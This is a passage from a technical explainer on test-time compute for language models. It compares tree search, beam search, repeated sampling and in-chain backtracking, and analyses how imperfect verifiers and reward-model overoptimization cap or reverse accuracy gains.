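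Yao and colleagues tested tree of thoughts with GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, on 100 of the harder puzzles from a ranked list of 1,362. GPT-4 solved 4% of them with ordinary chain of thought, 45% with tree of thoughts when it kept one partial answer per step, and 74% when it kept five.

The jump from 4% to 74% compares a single attempt with a search that took about 280 model calls per puzzle. Repeated sampling is a fairer comparison. When the model sampled 100 chains of thought per puzzle, at least one was correct for 49% of the puzzles, so tree search still did better, but by a much smaller margin. The Game of 24 also suits tree search unusually well, because it has only three steps and the model can often recognise a dead end.

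Chen and colleagues studied how accurate a scorer has to be before branching helps. To control the error rate, they built a scorer that looked up the correct result and then reversed its score with a set probability. They used it with re-ranking (best-of-n with five samples), iterative correction (revising complete programs for up to ten rounds), and a version of Monte Carlo tree search. The tasks were to write database queries for questions in English (the Spider and Bird benchmarks) and Python programs for the GSM8K maths problems.

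Re-ranking improved steadily as the scorer got better. Tree search did worse than the other two methods when the scorer was right 80% of the time or less, and began to beat them at about 90%. Chen and colleagues then measured how often real language models scored a correct program above a wrong one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time.

| Scorer | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
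| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

Only one of these nine figures is above 90%, and they measure accuracy at ranking pairs, which is not quite the same as the error rate in the simulation. Showing the scorer what happened when the program ran raised its accuracy by up to 30 points on queries. With real scorers, tree search still gained almost nothing over re-ranking and was at least 10 to 20 times slower. These models are old, and a good modern scorer might reach the threshold. That threshold probably depends on the task, since a deeper tree gives the scorer more chances to make a mistake.

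Tree search sometimes failed even with a perfect scorer for finished answers. On 25 Bird questions, it missed the right query but iterative correction found it. In 12 of these cases, tree search had to choose between partial queries with equal scores and chose wrongly. Such ties can easily happen early in the search, when every playout has failed and every option scores zero.

Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied how to divide computation among problems of different difficulty. They sorted MATH problems into five groups by how often the model solved them. Beam search helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems it did worse than best-of-n when both used a lot of computation, and on the hardest ones no method made much progress. By choosing the method to fit the difficulty, they could match best-of-n with as little as a quarter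 of the computation. For new problems, a program has to estimate the difficulty first, which also takes computation.

### Guided search against repeated sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with independent sampling as the number of finished answers grew. The table gives beam search's lead or deficit in coverage on MATH, with a 7-billion-parameter generator and a scorer that predicted success.

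| Difficulty | One finished answer | 32 finished answers |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 11.6 points ahead | 3.1 points behind |
| Level 3 | 21.3 points ahead | 15.6 points behind |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 7.0 points ahead | 23.9 points behind |

The losses at 32 answers were usually larger with process reward models. They also grew when the researchers tested on a difficulty level they had left out of training.

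The comparison counts finished answers, not computation. The program considered eight candidates for every partial answer it kept, so beam search generated roughly eight times as much text per finished answer as independent sampling, and it also had to score the candidates. Its early lead is therefore partly due to using more computation, and its later results would look even worse if the comparison counted tokens. However, coverage favors repeated sampling because it counts correct answers even if there may be no way to identify them. If the program had to return a single answer, the gap at 32 answers would probably be smaller.

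To find the cause of the failures, Yu and colleagues also sampled several continuations of every partial answer at each step to see which ones could still lead to the right result. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and the benchmark, one or more workable partial answers were available at some step and the scorer discarded them all. A larger beam only partly solves this, because the surviving partial answers often share a beginning. If all eight start with the same wrong step, they all contain the same mistake, whereas independent samples each start afresh.

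DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to improve a model with Monte Carlo tree search, in the style of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and described the difficulties in its report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025). There are far more ways to continue a text than there are moves in chess, so the developers limited how far each point in the tree could branch, which could leave the search stuck with a mediocre solution. They also found it hard to train a value model accurate enough to guide every step. DeepSeek concluded that search could still help at the time of answering if a good value model already existed, but its attempt to have the search and the model repeatedly improve each other failed. People sometimes cite this result as proof that tree search doesn't work for language models, which is a broader claim than DeepSeek made.

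### Guidance without strict pruning

A program can use step scores without always keeping the top-scoring steps. Fadeeva and colleagues propose a method that works as follows:

1. The generator writes one possible next step.
2. One scorer estimates the probability $V$ that the step is correct, and another estimates the probability $Q$ that the answer will end up right.
3. The program accepts the step with probability $(VQ)^\alpha$. Otherwise the generator tries again, up to five times in all.
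4. If the program has rejected all five, it picks one of them at random, with a strong preference for high scores.
5. The program repeats this until the answer is complete, produces five answers independently, and takes a majority vote.

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly the scores affect whether the program accepts a step. Suppose one step has $V = 0.95$ and $Q = 0.9$, and another has $V = 0.9$ and $Q = 0.8$. Their chances of acceptance are 86% and 72% with $\alpha = 1$, and 21% and 4% with $\alpha = 10$. With the larger exponent, the program is more than five times as likely to accept the higher-scoring step, but it can still accept the other. The program never ranks the five answers against each other for places in a beam, so one scoring error can't remove all of them.

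The accuracies below are averages over the five benchmarks. The computation is an estimate for one MATH problem, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

| Method | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 47.9% | 2.1 |
| Majority vote, 25 samples | 56.2% | 44.6 |
| Score-weighted vote, 25 samples | 59.4% | 253.1 |
| Beam search by predicted success, then a vote | 60.7% | 216.5 |
| Guided sampling with $\alpha = 10$ | 63.1% | 290.2 |

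Beam search worked well on MATH, the subject the scorers were trained on. Larger beams eventually lowered its accuracy on science questions and harder olympiad problems, where guided sampling was more stable.

### Revising and recombining whole drafts

When each state is a complete draft, the search can run tests on it or check its final answer, which it can't do with a partial draft. But every step requires writing a whole new draft, or at least making a pass over the old one. Chen and colleagues' iterative correction works this way, and in their simulations it usually did no better than re-ranking unless the scorer was perfect.

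Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, add ways of combining and trimming drafts. Their program can merge two drafts, move a useful part from one into another, join the beginning of one to the end of another, or delete the weakest part. When the parts of a draft depend closely on each other, as in a maths solution, cutting and pasting would produce nonsense, so the program prompts the model to write the combined version.

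The program also needs to know which drafts are worth combining. It has the model divide the task into smaller goals, each with its own check, and gives a draft partial credit for those it meets. The score for a goal $g$ is

$$s(g) = \alpha V_g + (1-\alpha) \times \text{average score of its sub-goals},$$

where $V_g$ is the result of the check on $g$ itself, and $\alpha$ here is the weight on that check. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and a task has two sub-goals. A draft that fails the whole task but meets one sub-goal scores 0.25. For a pair of drafts, the program counts a sub-goal as met if either draft meets it, so two drafts that meet different sub-goals score 0.5 together. The program tends to choose such pairs as the parents of a new draft.

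Xu and colleagues compared this with a majority vote and Monte Carlo tree search at what they describe as the same compute budget per problem. With Qwen3-14B, their method solved 49.4% of the problems from two years of AIME, against 46.7% for the vote and 43.3% for tree search. On LiveCodeBench it solved 37.1%, against 29.4% for the vote and 34.0% for tree search. Its lead over the vote on AIME is fewer than two of the 60 problems, but its lead on programming is more convincing. The tree search may have been a weak baseline, because it scored steps by prompting the model that wrote the answers instead of using a trained process reward model.

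The checks matter at least as much as the recombination. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues used the search to find training examples for logic puzzles. Without the sub-goals, the results were about the same as those of ordinary reinforcement learning, or worse. Combining drafts produces a lot of variety, but that variety is useful only if something can pick out the improvements.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

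A method's name may not describe what the program did. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (Hong, Yu and Pan, 2026) reports 74.6% on a set of 500 MATH problems, using best-of-16. The researchers used the tree mainly to make training data, branching off from sampled solutions at about half of the intermediate steps so that the scorer could learn from different outcomes of the same beginning. The scorer may well be good, since choosing with it gave 6.9% accuracy on the hardest problems, compared with 2.7% for a random choice and 1.7% for standard reward models. But these results don't show that branching during the answer helped.

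A fair comparison of methods has to include the computation used for generation, scoring and outside checks. Wei and colleagues propose reporting each of these separately, along with the elapsed time, and giving accuracy over a range of computation budgets rather than just one. Elapsed time has to be reported too because independent samples can run in parallel, while each step of a tree has to wait for the previous scores. If a method needs a specially trained scorer, the computation used to train it also counts, although it is spread over all the problems the scorer later handles.

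In the results from Fadeeva and colleagues, voting among 25 samples takes 44.6 trillion operations without scores and 253.1 trillion with them, so scoring uses about 82% of the larger total. Wei and colleagues suggest that using 20–30% of the computation for scoring usually works well. Among the methods that use a scorer, branching did slightly better, because beam search followed by a vote was more accurate than the score-weighted vote and used less computation.

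Guided sampling takes as much computation as an unscored vote among about 160 samples, though it would look comparable to a vote among 25 if we counted only samples. In a smaller test on 100 problems from each of three benchmarks, Fadeeva and colleagues extended the votes to as many as 64 samples, and guided sampling stayed among the best methods at nearly every budget.

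## Trying and backtracking within one chain of thought

Tree search needs an outside program to store partial answers and pick which one to extend. A reasoning model, a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, can work without such a program because it tries and drops approaches within a single text.

### An invented trace

Countdown is like the Game of 24, but the target can be any number. This invented trace shows a model making 49 from 2, 7, 8 and 25, using each number once. The right-hand column gives the closest equivalent in a tree search.

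| Text | Search component |
|---|---|
| 7 × 7 = 49, so I need a second 7 from 2, 8 and 25. | Choosing a branch |
| 25 − 8 − 2 = 15, and 25 − 2 × 8 = 9. | Expanding it |
| Neither is 7, and this looks unlikely to work. | Estimating its promise, then pruning |
| Back to the original four numbers. | Backtracking |
| 25 × 2 = 50 is close, and leaves 7, 8 and 50. | A new branch and a new state |
| 50 − 7 + 8 = 51. No. | A complete answer that fails the goal test |
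| 50 − 8 + 7 = 49, and I have used every number. | A complete answer that passes |

One model does all these jobs. Here it gave up on 7 × 7 after trying only two ways to combine 2, 8 and 25. It was right to give up, because no combination of those numbers makes 7, but the model had not established that none does.

### Where the success test has gone

The exact check took place during training, and nothing outside the model now checks the last line of the trace. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) gives DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K1.5 as examples of models whose training rewarded correct outcomes. The reward applies to the whole text, including any failed attempts. If texts that change approach at the right moment reach correct answers more often, training makes such changes more common, even though nobody has labelled them.

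On a new problem, the model has only its own judgement about when to change approach and when to stop, so it can accept a wrong answer or abandon a sound approach. If it can run code as it reasons, it regains an outside check on whatever the code can test.

### Training on written-out searches

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a small model to search in text before reasoning models were common. They wrote 12 conventional search programs for Countdown, ran them on 500,000 problems with four numbers each, and wrote out every run as text, including dead ends. The text showed the numbers remaining, each operation tried, each comparison with the target, and each return to an earlier state. It left out the scores that guided the programs, so the model had to learn which states were worth exploring.

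The researchers trained one model with 250 million parameters on these traces and another on correct solutions alone. The search model solved 51.27% of new problems, and the other solved 25.73%. The search model did better even though only 57% of its training traces reached the target. It also had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the numbers itself, and it made about two arithmetic errors per trace.

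Further training on correct answers raised the model's accuracy by about 5 or 6 points. The improved models then solved about 36% of a set of training problems whose original traces contained no solution. The dataset had only one trace per problem, so another of the 12 programs might have solved many of these. The models also solved about 4% of the problems that all 12 programs had failed to solve, which is better evidence that they had learned to do more than imitate the programs.

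The length of the search limits this approach. The model could handle 4,096 tokens, but a search with five numbers instead of four can take 60,000. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) notes that the original researchers therefore used search programs that wrote shorter traces but solved fewer problems.

### One long chain or many short ones

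Gandhi and colleagues did not compare the models using equal amounts of computation. A search trace can run to thousands of tokens, while a solution takes a few lines, so the solution-only model could have made many attempts with the computation used for one trace. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches with equal computation on Countdown and hard Sudoku puzzles. They trained one model on the traces of a depth-first search and another on solutions alone. The first wrote one long trace, the second made many independent attempts, and an exact check showed whether either had found a solution.

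Generating one long text takes more computation than generating several short ones with the same total length, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones in the same text. By Qin and colleagues' formula, one trace of 4,096 tokens takes their Countdown model about 1.4 times as much computation as 16 attempts of 256 tokens each.

| | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to a solution | 3 equations | 50–60 cells to fill |
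| Problems solved by the search that wrote the traces | 57% | 98% |
| Better method at equal computation | Independent attempts | Backtracking |

Qin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to depth. Mistakes add up over the steps, as pruning errors do in a search tree. At 90% accuracy per step, 73% of attempts get through three steps without a mistake, but only 0.3% get through 55. Each independent attempt starts from nothing, whereas a model that backtracks can keep the Sudoku cells it has already filled correctly. When they joined two Countdown problems into one deeper problem, independent attempts' lead over backtracking shrank and sometimes reversed. Using Sudoku puzzles with ten more cells filled in at the start narrowed backtracking's lead for the larger of two models, but results for the smaller one were unclear.

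Training on the Countdown traces also had drawbacks. The backtracking model solved much the same problems as the search it had copied, and making the model larger did not help. When the researchers left one intermediate step out of each training trace, the resulting model solved 124 of 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the original, and did about as well as independent attempts. The original model had apparently wasted tokens on steps it didn't need to write out.

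Reinforcement learning raised the backtracking model's score on Countdown to nearly 70%, well above the 57% of the search it had learned from. It also made the solution-only model much better on its first attempt, but that model gained little from more attempts, an example of the loss of coverage described earlier.

These results come from models with millions rather than billions of parameters, trained on only one kind of puzzle. They also assume an exact checker, which favours independent attempts.

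### Copying searches or learning from results

Setlur and colleagues ask which of two kinds of training better teaches a model to use a long answer. In the first, the model copies $n$ correct traces from an expert. In the second, which they call "verifier-based", it writes $n$ traces of its own and learns from labels for how well each one did. Verifier-based training includes both reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards and training a scorer for best-of-n.

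Their measure of performance also rewards speed. With a budget of $H$ tokens, a trace earns one point for every token left in the budget when it reaches the correct answer. A trace that reaches the answer after 3,000 of 10,000 tokens earns about 7,000 points, and one that never reaches it earns none.

They prove that imitation can fall short of the expert by about $H/\sqrt{n}$ points, while a simple method that uses labels falls short by at most about $H/n$. If $H$ and $n$ are both 10,000, these come to 100 points and 1 point, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof needs two conditions:

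- The starting model's traces for the same problem vary widely in how many tokens they need.
- The starting model has a reasonable chance of writing a trace that scores clearly above its own average.

Variation in the solutions makes imitation hard because the model has to copy quick solutions and long detours alike, without being told which are better. If labels provide that information, the model can learn from the variation. The bound on imitation is for the worst case, so imitation will often do better.

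One experiment on MATH problems trained a model to imitate traces that joined a random number of wrong solutions to a correct one. Best-of-n sampling with a trained scorer matched this model's accuracy using about an eighth of the tokens. But the imitation model did better on problems where the starting model's solutions varied little. The traces were also poor examples of backtracking, because they didn't show why an attempt failed or how to choose the next one.

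The theorem isn't an argument against backtracking in one chain. DeepSeek-R1 learned from rewards, which puts it on the verifier-based side even though nothing checks its answers at run time. (DeepSeek's failed attempt at tree search was a separate experiment.)

### The dispute over o1 and o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and a successor, o3, that December. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on a set of grid puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. François Chollet, who created the puzzles, suggested that o3 searches over programs in natural language, meaning chains of thought that describe how to solve a puzzle. In the explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Chollet cautioned that "we can only speculate" about the details.

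The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports a simpler description from the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese, who said that these models were still "just" language models, trained with reinforcement learning. On this account, any trying and backtracking happened in the text that one model wrote.

The puzzle results do not settle whether o3 uses tree search. ARC Prize tested o3 with 6 samples per puzzle in the cheaper setting and 1,024 in the more expensive one, about 171 times as many, so nearly all the extra computation seems to have gone into more samples. These counts confirm that the tests used repeated sampling, but they don't show how o3 produced each sample. OpenAI's charts for o1 also included a majority vote among 64 samples, and Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* points out that a benefit from many samples does not imply tree search.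 OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini* says that o3's performance keeps rising when it thinks for longer, which would be expected with or without tree search.

The idea that a search procedure guides each chain is therefore an inference from outside the company. McAleese was in a better position to know, although he gave only a brief description and no technical evidence. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a single model can write every chain while another program collects the answers. OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested, so conclusions about the preview may not apply to the released version.

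### Dividing a budget between width and depth

A developer using a reasoning model can run more chains in parallel (width) or let each one run longer (depth). For example, 40,000 tokens allow one chain of that length or eight chains of 5,000 tokens each. Using the same split for every problem wastes tokens on those that need only a few short chains.

In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code write the rule for dividing the budget, a method they call AutoTTS. They first recorded 128 chains for each problem and noted, every 500 tokens, what answer the model would give if it stopped there. A candidate rule could then open a new chain, extend one, look at its current answer, drop it, or finish and return an answer. The agent could test a rule by replaying the recorded chains, without running the language model again. It revised the rule over five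 rounds, which cost $39.90 and took 160 minutes.

The agent could see which rules led to correct answers on the problems used for development, but the finished rule relies on agreement between chains. According to The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms*, the rule opens more chains when confidence barely changes, gives extra computation to chains that agree with the current majority, and drops a dissenting chain only if it keeps diverging for several rounds.

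The table shows average accuracy on two maths competitions that the agent had not used. The numbers in brackets are tokens per problem, in thousands. Adaptive consistency is an older method that samples one chain at a time and stops when the answers agree strongly enough.

| Qwen3 model | Vote among 64 | Adaptive consistency | AutoTTS, smaller budget | AutoTTS, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
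| 0.6B | 23.2% (914) | 23.2% (617) | 21.8% (254) | 24.6% (481) |
| 1.7B | 34.3% (1,094) | 34.3% (594) | 38.6% (344) | 40.6% (646) |
| 4B | 60.1% (1,128) | 60.2% (333) | 59.8% (349) | 60.5% (649) |
| 8B | 62.8% (1,196) | 62.8% (486) | 61.1% (379) | 62.7% (711) |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise that AutoTTS with the smaller budget used about 69.5% fewer tokens than the 64-sample vote, with the same average accuracy. The saving over adaptive consistency is only about 35%. The average accuracy combines a large gain for the 1.7B model with small losses for the other three. On the 8B model, adaptive consistency was slightly more accurate than AutoTTS with the larger budget and used about a third fewer tokens. AutoTTS is a cheap way to find a good rule, but this rule isn't the best choice for every model.

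A single rule may not suit every user either. *From Pareto to Preference* (2026) uses the same replay method to look for rules that meet a particular user's requirements.

### Search, or text that resembles it

The case for calling this search is strongest for models like the one Gandhi and colleagues trained. Its traces have a fixed format, so a program can list every state visited and check every move. The model made errors in only 0.8% of its state exploration, and by trying alternatives it solved problems that a model trained on solutions could not. It seems unreasonable to deny that this is search just because the states are written in text.

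A reasoning model's ordinary prose is harder to assess. "Let me try another way" may introduce a new approach or the same one in different words. The model might also have settled on its answer before writing the attempts that seem to lead to it. Training that rewards only the final answer does not require the text to show accurately how the model reached that answer.

Some of the search can happen without appearing in the text. Qin and colleagues' model did better when its traces omitted a step, so it could evidently do part of the search internally. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons through repeated internal computation instead of written steps. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers tracked which answer the model favoured after each internal step. In 32% of cases, it favoured one answer for at least three steps and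 then switched to another, its final answer. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question. Of the switches, 52% led to the correct answer.

The result shows that a model can backtrack without writing anything, so a model may have backtracked even if its chain of thought contains no visible backtracking. It doesn't show that o1 or DeepSeek-R1 do this, because the model studied has a different design.

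Visible backtracking might instead have no effect, which an experiment can test. The experimenter takes a chain in which the model abandons an approach, deletes the failed attempt, and has the model continue many times from both the edited and the original text. If the failed attempt was useful, the model should make the same attempt more often when continuing from the edited text, or solve the problem less often with the same number of further tokens. If neither happens, the attempt probably contributed nothing to the answer.

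## What happens when the scorer makes mistakes

An imperfect scorer causes two problems. If the program accepts any answer that passes a check, some wrong answers get through and limit its accuracy no matter how many answers it samples. If the program returns the answer with the highest score, extra samples can make the result worse, because they also give it more chances to find an answer whose score is far too high.

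### A ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a share $p$ of the generator's answers to a problem is correct. The checker accepts correct answers at a rate $t$ (the true positive rate) and wrong ones at a rate $f$ (the false positive rate). Each sample then has a probability $pt$ of being correct and accepted, and $(1-p)f$ of being wrong and accepted. Among accepted answers, the share that is correct is

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

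This formula does not depend on the number of samples. With $p = 0.1$, $t = 1$ and $f = 0.05$, the result is 0.1/0.145, or 69%. More samples only make it more likely that the program accepts an answer. The table shows what happens when the program stops at the first accepted answer, or gives up after a set number of samples.

| Maximum samples | Correct with an exact checker | Correct with this checker | Wrong answer returned | Nothing accepted |
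|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 25.9% | 11.6% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 54.6% | 24.6% | 20.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 69.0% | 31.0% | 0% |

With three samples, the checker's errors lower accuracy by about one percentage point. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that with $n$ samples they reduce it by at most $nf$ on average, so with few samples an imperfect checker does almost as well as a perfect one. A trial with a few samples per problem can therefore be a poor guide to results with hundreds.

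The ceiling follows from the odds that an answer is correct, which are 1 to 9 before the check. The checker is 20 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, so the odds for an accepted answer are 20 to 9. On a harder problem where 1% of answers are correct, the odds for an accepted answer are 20 to 99, and the ceiling is 17%. To reach 95% on the original problem, the checker would have to accept no more than about 0.6% of wrong answers.

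If the checker also rejected half of the correct answers, the ceiling would fall from 69% to 53%. The program could make up for these rejections by sampling more only if $f = 0$.

Running the check again helps if its errors are random. If an LLM judge passes each wrong answer 5% of the time, independently on each reading, requiring an answer to pass twice reduces $f$ to 0.25% and raises the ceiling from 69% to 98%. But if 5% of wrong programs pass because no test covers their bug, they will pass every time, and the ceiling stays at 69%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* therefore treats repeated checks of the same candidate as dependent.

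### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan measured this ceiling for programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the unit tests from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the checker. They then ran the much larger test sets from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find out which accepted programs were correct. Each model generated at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

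One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded each number down to an integer. The program passed the original tests because they contained only integers, but it failed a larger test with decimals. Other accepted programs mishandled empty inputs or were too slow on large ones.

The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. For many of the weaker models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so these models could not catch up using those tests, however many programs they sampled.

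The researchers suspect that weak models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs. That may be true, but the formula would predict lower ceilings for weak models even if every model's wrong programs passed the tests equally often, because weak models write more wrong programs for each correct one. The comparison does not show how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

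Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, and 128 of the 321 from MBPP, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. People wrote these tests. Tests that a model writes for itself could also reject correct programs.

### When a wrong answer is costly

The table above counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, but a program with a hidden bug can be much worse than no program. The researchers therefore gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted between 0 and 8 for each wrong program that passed the tests, and assigned zero if nothing passed. They then varied the number of attempts, ignoring the amount of computation used.

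When accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models plotted, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. If errors were harmful enough, it was best not to try at all. When errors were less harmful, the best limit varied a lot between models, because accepted errors increased quickly with more attempts for some, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and slowly for others, such as Code Llama.

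The risk grows because a growing share of the remaining tasks are hard. The paper includes a simple model of this, with numbers based on Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy and the generator solves them 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The checker accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. We can use these figures to calculate what happens on each attempt, given that the checker rejected all the earlier ones.

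| Attempt | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 97% | 15.2% | 21.2% |

If a correct program is worth one point, another attempt is worthwhile when the chance of a correct program exceeds the chance of a wrong one multiplied by the penalty for an error. With a penalty of one point, the second attempt is worthwhile and the third isn't. With a penalty of two, the search should stop after one attempt. With a penalty of eight, even the first attempt loses points on average.

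### Choosing a pass mark

If a scorer gives grades, each possible pass mark has its own $t$ and $f$. A graph of $t$ against $f$ for every pass mark is called an ROC curve. Suppose a stricter pass mark lowers $t$ from 1 to 0.6 and $f$ from 0.05 to 0.01. With $p = 0.1$, the ceiling rises from 69% to 87%, but the average number of samples the program needs to find an answer it accepts rises from 6.9 to 14.5.

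Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive how far a procedure falls short of the best possible accuracy from the checker's two rates. For a program that samples until an answer passes, their result can be rearranged as

$$\text{accuracy} = p + \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{s},$$

where $s = pt + (1-p)f$ is the share of answers the checker accepts. The difference $t - f$ is called Youden's index. It is 0 for a checker that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

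Youden's index alone isn't enough to choose a checker. A checker with $t = 1$ and $f = 0.05$ has an index of 0.95, and so does one with $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0$. In our example, the first has a ceiling of 69% and the second 100%. For repeated sampling, a checker that sometimes rejects good answers is much better than one that sometimes accepts bad ones.

Mukherjee and colleagues also consider a developer who wants to limit how far the output moves from what the generator would normally write. Sampling until an answer passes makes every answer the checker accepts $1/s$ times as likely, or 6.9 times in the example, which may exceed the limit. They propose a version that stays within the limit by sometimes accepting an answer the checker rejected. When the limit is too loose to affect the result, the checker's errors determine the accuracy.

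### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-n can do worse than level off. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are good, 79% are mediocre, and 1% are bad but get the highest score. The scorer gives them 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0 respectively. Best-of-n returns a good answer if the sample has no bad answers and at least one good one. The probability of no bad answers is $0.99^n$, and the probability that all the answers are mediocre is $0.79^n$, so

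$$\text{chance of a good answer} = 0.99^n - 0.79^n.$$

| Samples | Good answer returned | Bad answer returned | Average score of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 57% | 4% | 0.69 |
| 14 | 83% | 13% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

The first few samples help because they usually include a good answer and rarely include a bad one. After 14 samples, the program almost always has a good answer, and more samples mainly add chances to find a bad one. The average score keeps rising, so a developer who looked only at the scores would think the procedure was still improving.

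The same scorer would work well with a pass mark of 0.8. A program that accepted the first answer to reach it would be right 20 times out of 21, or about 95% of the time, however large its budget. This program ignores differences in score among answers that pass, whereas best-of-n always picks a bad answer over a good one when both pass.

If the scorer's errors are rarer, the share of good answers still falls eventually, but it takes more samples. If 0.1% of the answers were bad and 79.9% mediocre, the best number of samples would be 24, and 97% of the returned answers would be good. With 1,000 samples, only 37% would be good. A standard test of the scorer might miss such an error, because an error on one answer in a thousand barely changes average accuracy.

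### Measuring the rise and fall

The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates was an early example of this pattern. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label which of two answers was better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then chose answers with a smaller model and measured the quality of those answers with the gold model.

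For best-of-n, the gold score relative to a single sample closely followed the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the generator's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants fitted to the data. The first term gives the early gain and the second gives the later loss. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance.

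With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain is 0.64 with 4 samples, peaks at 1.00 with about 150, and falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. It reaches zero at about 24 million samples. The fall is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

The researchers chose the curve using results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000 well. This is much better evidence for the curve than a good fit to the results used to choose it. Larger reward models and more training comparisons both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far to optimise with a given number of comparisons.

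A larger generator did not make the problem noticeably worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although selection helped the larger generator less.

The curve turns down only if the scorer's errors are unusually large or frequent among the highest scores, as they are in the example with the bad 1%. Ordinary random noise doesn't have this effect. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, both follow normal distributions, and both vary by the same amount. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then expected to be 1.5 points better than average. The expected improvement is half what the score suggests, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

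The gold model is a convenient stand-in for human judges, but it has the same basic design as the models trained to imitate it, and it always ranks the same pair of answers the same way. The experiment shows how selection behaves when one model approximates another. The curve might be different with human judgements.

### When best-of-n is not the best choice

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how much an imperfect reward model can lower answer quality. The reward model's error, $\varepsilon$, is the square root of the average squared difference between score and true quality over the generator's usual answers. A second number, $C$, measures how rare the desired answers are. If the aim is to return correct answers, and 10% of the generator's answers are correct, $C$ is 10.

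When scores run from 0 to 1, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that best-of-n falls short of the desired quality by at most about

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term is the risk of not finding a good answer, which shrinks with more samples. The second is the risk of choosing an answer whose score is wrong, which grows with more samples. Best-of-n can make an answer up to $n$ times as likely as it is in a single sample, so the average squared error among the answers it returns can be up to $n\varepsilon^2$. The square root of that is the second term, $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two terms add up to 0.54 for 20 samples, 0.20 for 100 and 0.33 for 1,000. These sums are upper limits, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

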